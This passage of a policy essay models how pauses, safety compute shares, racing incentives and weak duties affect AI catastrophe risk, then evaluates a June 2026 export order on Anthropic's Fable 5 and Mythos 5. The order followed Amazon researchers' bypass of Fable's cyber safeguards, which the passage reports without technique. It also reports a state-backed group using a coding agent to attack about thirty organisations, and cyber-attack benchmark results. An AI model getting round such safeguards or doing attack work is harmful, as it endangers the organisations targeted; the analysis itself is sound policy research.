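Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a developer that halves the computing power it uses for capability research keeps 71% of its speed. With a fixed stock of chips, the takeoff would last 25.5 months instead of 18.

The stock also grows while the developer goes slowly. If computing power doubles every six months, research capacity doubles every twelve. Over 18 months, the full-speed developer accumulates 2^1.5 − 1, or 1.83, units of research capacity. The slower one needs √2 times as much on the same scale, which takes 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √2), or 22.1, months. The delay is therefore about four months. To gain a full year, the developer would have to cut its research share from 50% to 7.7%.

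Halving research gains four months, which seems small, but it also frees a quarter of the developer's computing power. The next table applies Gan's baseline formulas to different uses of that computing power.

| Research / safety / customers | End of takeoff | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 5 / 45 (full speed) | Month 18 | 75.0% |
| 25 / 5 / 70 (freed computing power goes to customers) | Month 22.1 | 65.9% |
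| 50 / 30 / 20 (safety gains at customers' expense) | Month 18 | 41.5% |
| 25 / 30 / 45 (freed computing power goes to safety) | Month 22.1 | 29.0% |

The delay alone removes nine points of risk, while giving the same amount of computing power to safety removes more than 33 points with no delay. An evaluator who estimates only how many months a rule gains could therefore miss most of T, or credit the rule with a benefit that depends on a second rule about how companies use their chips.

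### Taking computing power from customers or from research

Gan compares two sources of extra computing power for safety by how much customers lose per unit of hazard removed. Taking computing power from customers reduces their services immediately but doesn't delay capabilities. Taking a unit from capability research removes about 25% more hazard, because the delay gives knowledge longer to accumulate, but customers have to wait for better models.

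The main comparison lets customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would receive during a full-speed takeoff, or about two months' worth.

| Policy | Risk, starting from 75% | Risk, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant safety share of 14.8%, taken from customers | 58% | 16% |
| Larger safety share early on, taken from customers | 51% | 14% |
| The same, with cuts to capability research allowed | 50% | 13% |

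The last row assumes that customers can't use the computing power a finished takeoff would free. This assumption is more favourable to cutting research, but the cuts still add less than one point. In the second row, safety's share of all computing power starts above a third and falls back to 5% by the middle of the capability range. Early safety research protects everything that follows, and customers lose less at that stage because the models serving them are weaker.

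If set high enough, a legal minimum for safety computing could thus achieve much of what supporters want from pacing without slowing development. This holds only while customers give up a modest amount of computing power. As they give up more, each further unit is a greater loss to them, and capability research becomes the better source. Capability research is also the better source when research takes more than about 64% of a company's computing power. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, although that share includes free users and internal work other than research. Gan concludes that, on those accounts, extra safety computing should come from capability research.

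The reductions are less secure than they look because they rely on several simplifications. Gan assumes that half of the usual safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and that early knowledge keeps its full value for later systems. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, perhaps because a very capable AI still under control could help align its successors. In one variant where the danger continues after the takeoff, a constant rule that stays within the same limit on lost services leaves a 99% risk of catastrophe. The rule also works only if regulators can tell safety work from capability research, and the exemptions discussed earlier have the same problem.

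### Computing power that piles up during a pause

Opponents of a pause warn that chips would keep accumulating while nobody used them for frontier training, so progress would jump when the pause ended. The AI Futures Project supports pausing but shares this concern, calling the idle chips "dry tinder" that could lead to a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. Companies can also store up better algorithms, as noted earlier in the discussion of compute caps.

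In Gan's model, the jump in computing power after a pause can reduce risk. Suppose safety research achieves nothing and the developer pauses for a year at the start. Its computing power quadruples during the pause, so after resuming it spends less time at each dangerous level. The pause adds 0.028 to the total hazard and the faster passage removes 0.201, so the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. If the pause starts after month 12.8, it adds more hazard than the faster passage removes.

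This result depends on the assumption that step hazard is determined only by how far capability advances. If testers have half as long to examine each new model, each step probably becomes more dangerous, and a rapid catch-up could cancel the benefit. That seems likely, since some safety problems take calendar time to notice and repair.

A better reply is that the government can regulate the restart. After a year's pause, the developer needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to follow its original path. In Gan's baseline, the risk is 15% if a year-long pause moves research computing into safety and development then resumes at its original pace. The risk is 20% if a similar pause starts six weeks later and research then returns to its full share of computing power. In the most extreme version, all computing power goes to safety for a year, and afterward safety gets everything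 the slower restart doesn't need. This reduces the risk to 2%, but customers get no service for 30 months.

The objection is therefore strongest against a pause that ends abruptly when an agreement collapses or a law expires. The philosopher Toby Ord told Robert Wiblin that a moratorium would be better than a pause, because a pause implies that development resumes automatically, whereas a moratorium would require society to decide whether to resume. But that requirement helps only if the authority that imposed the pause can still enforce limits when the pause ends.

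### Waiting for stronger models to study

If safety researchers learn most from the strongest models, an early pause wastes time that would be more useful later. Amodei compares slowing down in 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Partly for the same reason, the AI Futures Project prefers to gain time late in the takeoff.

Gan tested this by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, and by assuming that half of early knowledge becomes irrelevant to later systems. Each row below starts from a 75% risk and adds a 12-month pause in which research computing goes to safety.

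| Productivity by the end | Early knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both changes apply, and then by three points. It also carries a risk that the table leaves out. The AI Futures Project points out that the government may change its mind, or may not agree that the time has come until developers have passed more dangerous milestones. Because so much of the hazard comes in the last three months, misjudging the date slightly could lose most of the benefit.

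However, Gan's threefold increase may be too small. The comparison with bacteria implies a far greater difference between weak and strong models, and a large enough difference would justify waiting. But if researchers can already learn as much from today's models as Amodei believes, this argument was much stronger in 2023 than it is now. The objection depends on how much more researchers could learn from the next generations of models, and whether they could learn it before those models became too dangerous to keep using.

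Some safety work does not need stronger models. Reed reports that the organisation Resolution plans to work on theory, partly because experiments on frontier models can only approximate superintelligence with weaker systems.

### The danger of standing still

A pause leaves people exposed to other dangers that advanced AI might reduce. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) lists synthetic biology, nanotechnology and autonomous weapons, and argues that an aligned superintelligence would probably help humanity survive them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes Leopold Aschenbrenner's related argument about economic growth. Faster growth may raise the yearly risk, but it can shorten the period before society is rich enough to spend heavily on safety, so total risk may be lower.

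The usual reply is to delay dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, an approach called differential technological development. A pause on training new frontier models fits this approach fairly well because defenders and medical researchers can keep using existing models. A rule that also restricted existing models would fit it badly.

The value of waiting also depends on the background risk of catastrophe. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a model by Damon Binder in which the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the background hazard rate. Suppose a launch today has an 80% chance of going well, and another year of work would raise that to 81%. That is a proportional improvement of 1.25%, so waiting is worthwhile if the background risk is below about 1.25% a year. With Gan's yield, a year's pause raises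 the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25% to 60%, and no plausible background risk would outweigh that. Background risk is therefore a serious objection to waiting only if safety research makes slow progress or the risk from AI is already low.

Bostrom reaches a less cautious conclusion by also counting ordinary deaths, about 170,000 a day, many of which a superintelligence might prevent. If people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 after a successful launch, launching immediately gives them a higher life expectancy than never launching, even at a 96% risk of killing everyone. When Bostrom allows for safety progress and the initial risk is high, the best choice is often to wait, typically for less than ten years. Very fast safety progress favours launching earlier because the work is soon done, and very slow progress does too because waiting achieves too little.

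These results depend on Bostrom's moral choice to count only the interests of people alive today. Someone who also counts future generations would give extinction far more weight and could accept a much longer delay. In either case, T does not include the deaths that a delay fails to prevent. These deaths are a harm of the rule, so an evaluation has to count them separately.

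## How competing developers respond to a rule

Gan's single-developer model represents rivals only as a limit on how long the developer can wait. Real rivals would also respond to a rule, which can change several terms of the formula at once. If one company slows down and the others speed up, L rises and T falls. If one company does more safety work and its business partner then does less, the rule also adds to S. Nobody can observe responses to a rule that doesn't exist yet, so economists use game theory to work out each company's best response to the others.

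### Why developers race

A developer that speeds up keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger, because a catastrophe would also ruin its rivals. Gan's paper on prizes and shared hazard estimates how much this incentive speeds up three competing developers. Each goes through the takeoff period with its own models and chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any of the three destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, one company wins a commercial prize worth as much as everything else the three own. A company with a one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55% of the time.

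Each company will accept another month of delay only if the month lowers the total hazard by enough. Three companies deciding together would require a reduction of 0.25% (0.0025 on the scale where the full-speed total is 1.386). That is simply the cost of waiting a month, since one of them will win the prize in any case. A company deciding alone counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, so it requires three times as much. It also wants compensation for its worse odds of winning:

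required reduction = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly cost of waiting, κ is the advantage from a month's lead, and π is the prize's share of the companies' total value. A company acting alone would refuse a one-month wait that removed 5%, although all three would gain if they all accepted it.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
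|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule that delays the end by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

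The 69-month takeoff maximises the companies' joint profit in the model, but it would require them to give up almost all capability research for years. The result depends on a low cost of waiting, about 3% a year, and on leaving out revenue from customers. The model also leaves out foreign developers, who could catch up long before month 69. The rule with a one-year limit is a more realistic comparison and still lowers risk by 28 percentage points.

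The model can't confirm that competition makes companies spend half their computing power on research, because Gan assumed that share and chose κ to produce it. It shows that losses from waiting and the shared hazard are too weak to explain such a fast race, since together they account for only 0.75% of the required 8.25%. The prize's share of the risk is less clear. Making the prize independent of speed closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if that change comes first, but only 39% if each company already counts all the hazard its research adds. The average of the two is 65%, or 44% if the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%.

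In principle, liability law could make each company account for the full hazard. In Gan's model, that change alone would cut research to 3.1% of computing power and the risk to 33%. But no company could pay for an irreversible loss of human control, so liability would achieve less in practice.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hit them anyway. The effect of limiting each firm's resources also changes at that number. With fewer firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer because some go to safety, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of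 Public Policy (2026). A limit on total computing power could therefore increase risk in an industry with few firms. This objection doesn't apply directly to SB 27's cap, which doesn't change the total.

### One company's restraint and a rule for everyone

Gan compares a cut in research by one of the three companies with the same cut by all of them.

| Research share after the cut | Rivals' share if only one company cuts | Risk if one cuts | Risk if all cut |
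|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even when one company nearly stops, the risk falls by only 18 percentage points, compared with 69 under the common rule. Most of that drop comes from the company's own restraint. If its rivals carried on at 50%, the risk would be about 61%, and their response lowers it by only another four points. A voluntary pledge by all three to go this slowly wouldn't last, because each would gain by breaking it.

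In Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors' model, competitors should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down if the prize is worth more than N × (N − 2) times one company's other value, where N is the number of companies, and by speeding up if it is worth less. The threshold is 3 for three companies and 8 for four. Gan's baseline ratio is exactly 3, where a small cut has no effect on rivals. Nobody has measured the real ratio, and a slightly different estimate could lead the model to predict that rivals slow down or speed up.

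Companies may also restrain themselves if they can watch one another and react. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed rate, and disaster is possible only while the best AI system is ahead of it. The firms race if the hazard is low and pace themselves if it is high. At intermediate hazard levels, either pattern can persist. A temporary rule might then have a lasting effect by moving firms from racing to pacing themselves, but only if each expects the other to keep doing so after the rule ends.

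The hazard must be large for pacing to pay. When both firms are level with safety, pacing earns them more than a permanent race if

hazard > (1 − g) × growth of profits in a race

where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If racing would make profits grow by 40% a year and safety can advance at half of top speed, the hazard has to exceed 20% a year. Executives who put it at 2% would have no such reason to slow down.

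Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm can hide new capabilities for months, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. A testing requirement that delays public release could therefore encourage racing by keeping models hidden for longer. Requiring companies to disclose internal capabilities when testing begins would reduce this problem.

In Gan's model, companies would have no incentive to race if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. They would all slow to the pace they'd set by agreement. Real companies publish late and keep some findings private, which restores part of the incentive.

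### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary safety pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
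- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The Accord sets no penalties or limit on speed, and it doesn't require companies to publish audit results. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

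Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because each company gains as much from speed as before. Its audits could still lead to more safety work, so Gan tests a generous version in which every company gives safety 25% of its computing power, five times the baseline. Better safety makes speed less dangerous, so the companies raise research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls from 75% to 54%. By Gan's formulas, it would have fallen to about 46% if they had kept research at 50%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

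The companies' response is probably too strong in this test. Research at 75% and safety at 25% leave nothing for customers, which is possible only because the model doesn't include customer revenue. A company that needed to keep its customers would speed up less, and the risk would be between 46% and 54%. The 4% figure again depends on capability research almost stopping. A common rule with a one-year limit would leave a much higher risk.

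The Accord requires no minimum share for safety, so the 54% isn't a forecast for it. If audits changed nothing in practice, the risk would stay at 75%. Audits could also make safety research more productive without giving it more computing power. A 25% improvement would lower the risk to 63% if the companies kept to their old speed, but in Gan's model they speed up again and the risk ends at 66%. The model leaves out the possibility that an auditor finds a flaw serious enough to stop a training run. OpenAI's September pause shows that a company will sometimes stop for such a reason, so audits may cause short delays even if they don't change the incentive to race.

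Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering giving the agreement legal force. That would make the audits compulsory but still leave each company free to choose its speed. The Accord could also affect the chances of a stricter law. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* considers whether weak rules make stronger ones seem normal or reduce demand for more, and finds no clear evidence for either.

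### Where the racing model stops fitting

For some plausible inputs, no value of κ makes three companies choose a 50% research share:

- The takeoff lasts less than about 13 months.
- The full-speed risk is below about 11.8%.
- A year's pause at the start would leave the risk above about 49%, instead of the assumed 40%.
- State hazard makes up more than about 79% of the total.

These limits exclude some mainstream views. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's median takeoff forecasts range from 9 to 18 months, and that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. The surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, as Gan's model does. Researchers' risk estimates under that assumption should be higher, though perhaps not for every researcher.

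Companies still race outside these limits. If κ keeps its original value and the takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months, they race harder and put 95% of their computing power into research. When the full-speed risk is 10%, a month's delay removes only 0.63% of hazard, less than the 0.75% that companies require to accept the delay even without a prize for being first. They would therefore put more than 50% of their computing power into research just to avoid waiting, and a policy that reduced the rewards of being first would not bring that share below 50%.

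The safety benefit of a common rule also depends heavily on the starting risk. If the full-speed risk is 25%, a common rule with no time limit lowers it to 3.8%. That is still a large proportional reduction, but it removes only 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the baseline.

### When a weak duty makes a product less safe

Developers also respond to companies that build on their models. For example, a software firm might adapt a general-purpose model to summarise doctors' notes. A regulator could place safety duties on the original developer, the adapter or both. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari show that a weak duty on the adapter alone can make the product less safe than no rule would.

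In the model, the developer moves first and chooses how much performance and safety to build in. The adapter may then add more of either, and the two companies share the revenue. Customers pay for both performance and safety. Each company's costs rise with the square of what it adds, so every further improvement is more expensive. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety, and both companies obey it or leave the market.

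In the paper's basic example, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the companies split equally. With no rule, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, so the product reaches 0.50. Suppose the law then requires the adapter to deliver a product with at least 0.40. The product already meets this standard, but the developer can cut its contribution to zero, knowing that the adapter must make up the difference. The developer loses 0.05 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs. The adapter raises its contribution from 0.25 to 0.40, and the finished product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

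The table applies the paper's formulas to other rules. Profits include what the companies earn from performance.

| Rule | Developer adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Adapter must deliver 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| Adapter must deliver 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.488 | 0.128 |
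| Developer must add 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.353 | 0.450 |
| Developer must add 0.30 and adapter must deliver 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.398 | 0.398 |
| Developer must add 0.50 and adapter must deliver 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

The duty on the adapter backfires here only if it is between 0.375 and 0.50. Below 0.375, the developer would lose more revenue than it saved. Above 0.50, the product becomes safer, although the adapter pays for all the safety work. At 0.75, the adapter is close to quitting, and a stricter rule would force the developer to contribute again or lose the product.

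A rule that binds both an AI developer and the company that adapts its model can raise both companies' profits and give customers a safer product. Both companies would earn more if each did extra safety work. Without a rule, though, the adapter, which moves last, would do less than it had promised, and the developer, expecting this, would do less too. The rule makes their promises credible, so both do the extra work.

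Laufer and his co-authors prove that, with costs of this form, some weak duty on adapters will backfire whenever both companies would invest in safety and performance without a rule. Letting the companies negotiate how to split the revenue doesn't prevent this. The proof of mutual gains relies on a stricter condition, that investing in one quality doesn't make the other much cheaper or much more expensive. Duties on the developer alone never backfire in the model, so this objection doesn't apply to California's SB 53 or SB 27.

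For a rule to backfire, customers must also pay for safety. Otherwise the companies would add none without a rule, so a rule couldn't make the product less safe. The result is therefore more relevant to a medical product that gives bad advice than to a catastrophe whose victims are mostly not customers. The model also treats one company's safety work as a substitute for the other's. In practice, an adapter can't easily find a flaw in the original AI model, as Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* points out. A product could pass the adapter's tests and still be more dangerous than its safety score suggested.

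In the formula, the developer's cut belongs under S. A rule like this would look useful if judged by coverage alone, because the regulated company does improve its work. The earlier comparison with existing law suggested only that a law repeating an industry's current practice would add little. However, such a law may do harm if it binds only adapters.

### Evidence that real firms behave this way

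Neither model uses data on how companies responded to a rule. Testing Gan's model would require knowing how each developer divides its computing power before and after a rival slows down. The model predicts that if one of three developers made a large and lasting cut, the other two would reduce the share they use for research from about 50% to 35%. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 are poor tests because they were short or applied mainly to releases, and the security incidents that led to them may also have made rivals more cautious. SB 27's monthly reports would provide better data if the bill passes.

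The Accord offers another test of Gan's model, which predicts that companies that do more safety work because of audits will also raise their research share. If they instead take the computing power for safety out of research, the model is wrong about the direction of their response, and the audits would do more good than Gan estimates.

Gan estimates that a three-month lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.25. Researchers could estimate how much a head start is worth by comparing how long companies kept the customers they won while their models were ahead. Even a rough estimate of κ would help, because halving it lowers the racing companies' research share from 50% to 8%, and doubling it raises the share to 95%.

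Executives' support for common rules fits the racing models, but it is weak evidence for them. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn regulation could mainly protect established companies and their profits, which would also explain the support. If the leader offered to accept a limit that burdens it more than its followers, that would be harder to explain as self-protection.

To detect backfiring, researchers would have to test both the original model and the finished product before and after a new duty on adapters, and compare the results with a similar market without the duty. Finding that the developer did less safety work would not be enough, because the adapter might have more than made up for it. A developer that sells one model to many industries has little reason to weaken it because of a rule in one of them, so the best places to look are models made for a single industry and duties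 that cover most adapters at once. Contracts might give earlier signs, if developers began to drop promises about testing or pass responsibility to adapters, but lawyers often make such changes to limit liability even when the engineers change nothing.

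## The June 2026 export order on two AI models, evaluated step by step

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening. The order lasted 18 days. It is a useful test of the accounting because its dates are known and it is fairly well documented.

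Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for giving vetted organisations powerful models for defensive security work. Glasswing had started in April with 12 companies and an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and soon added about 40 more US software companies. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Anthropic then gave the government a list of 111 further organisations, which the administration approved, and later added about 50 to the list.

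Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon notified Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, as Herrera and Nolan report. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order the next day. It applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those working in the United States and at Anthropic, and carried criminal and civil penalties (News Times, 2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked all users.

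On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable became publicly available again the next day.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Commerce did not publish the order, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. In it, Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible (Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*).

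White House adviser David Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the bypass, that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. The administration then acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware. Officials were already worried that Anthropic had been adding organisations to Glasswing, including a South Korean telecommunications firm they suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was also pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out. An official said the order left out other companies' models because none had reached the level of Mythos (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)).

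Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said other public models could find them too, and that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. A source close to the company said officials had raised no objection when told of the launch in advance, then gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down and did not describe the threat. Officials say they had already spent hours asking for cooperation.

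Anthropic and the government were partly arguing about different risks. Anthropic's answer addressed what one bypass of Fable allowed. The government was also worried about who might gain access to Mythos, where a bypass matters little because the model has fewer safeguards. There is fairly good public evidence about the bypass but little about diversion to foreign intelligence services.

### How much cyber risk the models carried

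The capability behind the order was real. In the spring, Britain's AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model finished the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to a summary in AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The next best model averaged 16. Anthropic itself wrote in its launch post for Fable that models of this class "present significant risks".

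There were grounds to worry about diversion. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 to attack roughly thirty organisations, with the agent doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic bars use of its products from within China, but the ban did not keep that group out. There were also reports that unauthorised parties had gained access to restricted models, and that a Chinese-linked group had already used the Amazon bypass. The second report came from unnamed sources, and *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that it was unclear what evidence the government had for it. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it.

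The bypass seems to have added very little. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had used the bypass to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to get code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned the code. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outsiders broadly agreed. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, thought the government's response was far out of line with the report's contents. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, said that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks (Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*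 (2026)).

The reported bypass therefore added almost no risk beyond that of the models already on sale. But a, the restricted activity's share of the risk, could still be higher, because Fable might have had worse bypasses that nobody had found. Testers had spent thousands of hours without finding one that enabled a wide range of attacks, but Anthropic expects someone eventually will. The government could reasonably argue that if Amazon found a minor bypass within two days, an intelligence service might find a more serious one. There is no public estimate of how likely that was, or of the baseline risk R for attacks of this kind.

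The restriction's short duration limits its direct benefit. If the models posed a constant risk throughout the year, removing them for 18 days would cut that year's risk by 4.9%.

### Whom the order covered

The legal definition of a foreign person excludes US citizens and lawful residents but includes companies incorporated abroad. Anthropic already barred users in China, so most of the people the order newly covered were customers in allied countries and foreign employees in the United States, not the people it was meant to stop.

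But because the models went offline for everyone, the shutdown also stopped any Chinese or Russian agent using a false identity or an American front company. Coverage, c, was therefore close to 1 for these two models. It would have been lower if Anthropic had been able to check nationality and cut off only the users the order covered, because an adversary could have hired an American to type the prompts.

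The order's coverage might not have lasted. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Commerce had issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, saying that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill to extend Commerce's authority to remote access was still before Congress. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later. A forecast made on 12 June of the order's effect should have allowed for the chance that a court would suspend it.

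### What attackers could have used instead

For the tasks in Amazon's report, attackers had plenty of substitutes. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the one exploit demonstration. For Mythos-level attacks, the best evidence is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights later. The two government institutes tested it on the same 32-step network and on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The hardest milestone on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target.

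| Model | ExploitBench score | Flaws exploited to full code execution | Average steps on the network | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June | 24% | Not given | 11 of 32 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 of 41 | 17 of 32 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading US closed models | Not given | 20 of 41 on average | 28.5 of 32 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

Nobody could have switched to Kimi K3 during the order, because it came out 16 days after the order ended. Its results are therefore an upper limit on what open-weight models offered in June, and are more useful for judging a longer order. If the controls had lasted into August, attackers would have had an open-weight model that could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network on its own, and whose safeguards did not block the attempts. It would still have been much worse than the best American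 models at writing exploits.

The comparison has other limits. Kimi K3's exploit results come from a single benchmark, where it succeeded at none of 41 tasks, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. The simulated network has no active defenders. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare Kimi K3 with something close to Mythos 5 rather than with Fable as the public could use it.

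That last difference can reverse the sign of the displacement effect. Average steps are a crude measure of usefulness, and the leading closed models can stand in for Anthropic's. On that measure, an attacker who moved from Mythos 5 to GLM-5.2 would lose about 60% of the help (11 steps against 28.5), so m, the relative danger of the displaced activity, is about 0.4. For Fable, m depends on the safeguards. If Fable's safeguards stopped more than about 61% of harmful requests, GLM-5.2 with no effective safeguards was more useful to an attacker, and at 90% it was nearly four times as useful. Steps exaggerate the value of a weak model, because an attack that stalls halfway may do no damage. Even so, displacement is a much stronger objection to restricting Fable than to restricting Mythos.

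The leakage rate L is unknown, since nobody has published how many attackers switched models, or whether many were using Fable before the order. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June, at the government's request, another developer released its new models first to a small group of trusted partners. That made it harder to replace Mythos with the next closed model, but did not restrict models already on sale.

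### Who lost defensive and safety work

Stamos organised an open letter in which nearly 150 security leaders asked the administration to reverse the order (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)). They argued that defenders need AI to find and fix flaws faster than adversaries do. They also described Fable's cyber safeguards as so aggressive that security professionals joked about them on launch day, which weakens the case for Fable in particular (Defense One (2026)). Fable was passing many security questions to a weaker model, so defenders probably lost fairly little when it became unavailable. Its other users lost more. A British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had been using it.

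Mythos 5 was a greater loss for defenders. At the repair rate assumed earlier (half of the remaining flaws every two months with the model, none without it), a two-week interruption leaves about 17% more flaws open at any later date. The real figure was probably smaller, because partners had been using Mythos Preview since April and had had Mythos 5 for only three days. If they could go back to the older model, they lost only Mythos 5's improvements over it. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that organisations' immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than they can fix them, in which case a security team with a backlog from May could work through it in June without a new model.

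Foreign partners lost access for longer. Many of the organisations that Anthropic added to Glasswing in the spring were overseas, and the June list of approved organisations did not restore their access. On 30 June, after the controls had ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to Mythos 5 to its international partners. In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, Ferren argues that this also harms the United States, because American bases in countries such as Japan depend on local power, water and communications.

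Anthropic's foreign employees could not use either model from 12 to 26 June. The company has not said how many of them work on safety or what they did instead, so the amount of safety research this stopped is unknown. Press accounts of "foreign-born" staff overstate the number affected, because citizens and lawful residents were exempt.

The order could also cause less direct losses that last longer. Moussouris said that any fix for the reported behaviour would make the model less useful to defenders, and other experts feared that companies would remove defensive abilities to avoid punishment. Companies might also become slower to tell the government about problems in their own or their partners' models. One short order isn't enough evidence to tell whether either has happened.

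### Did the 18 days produce better safeguards?

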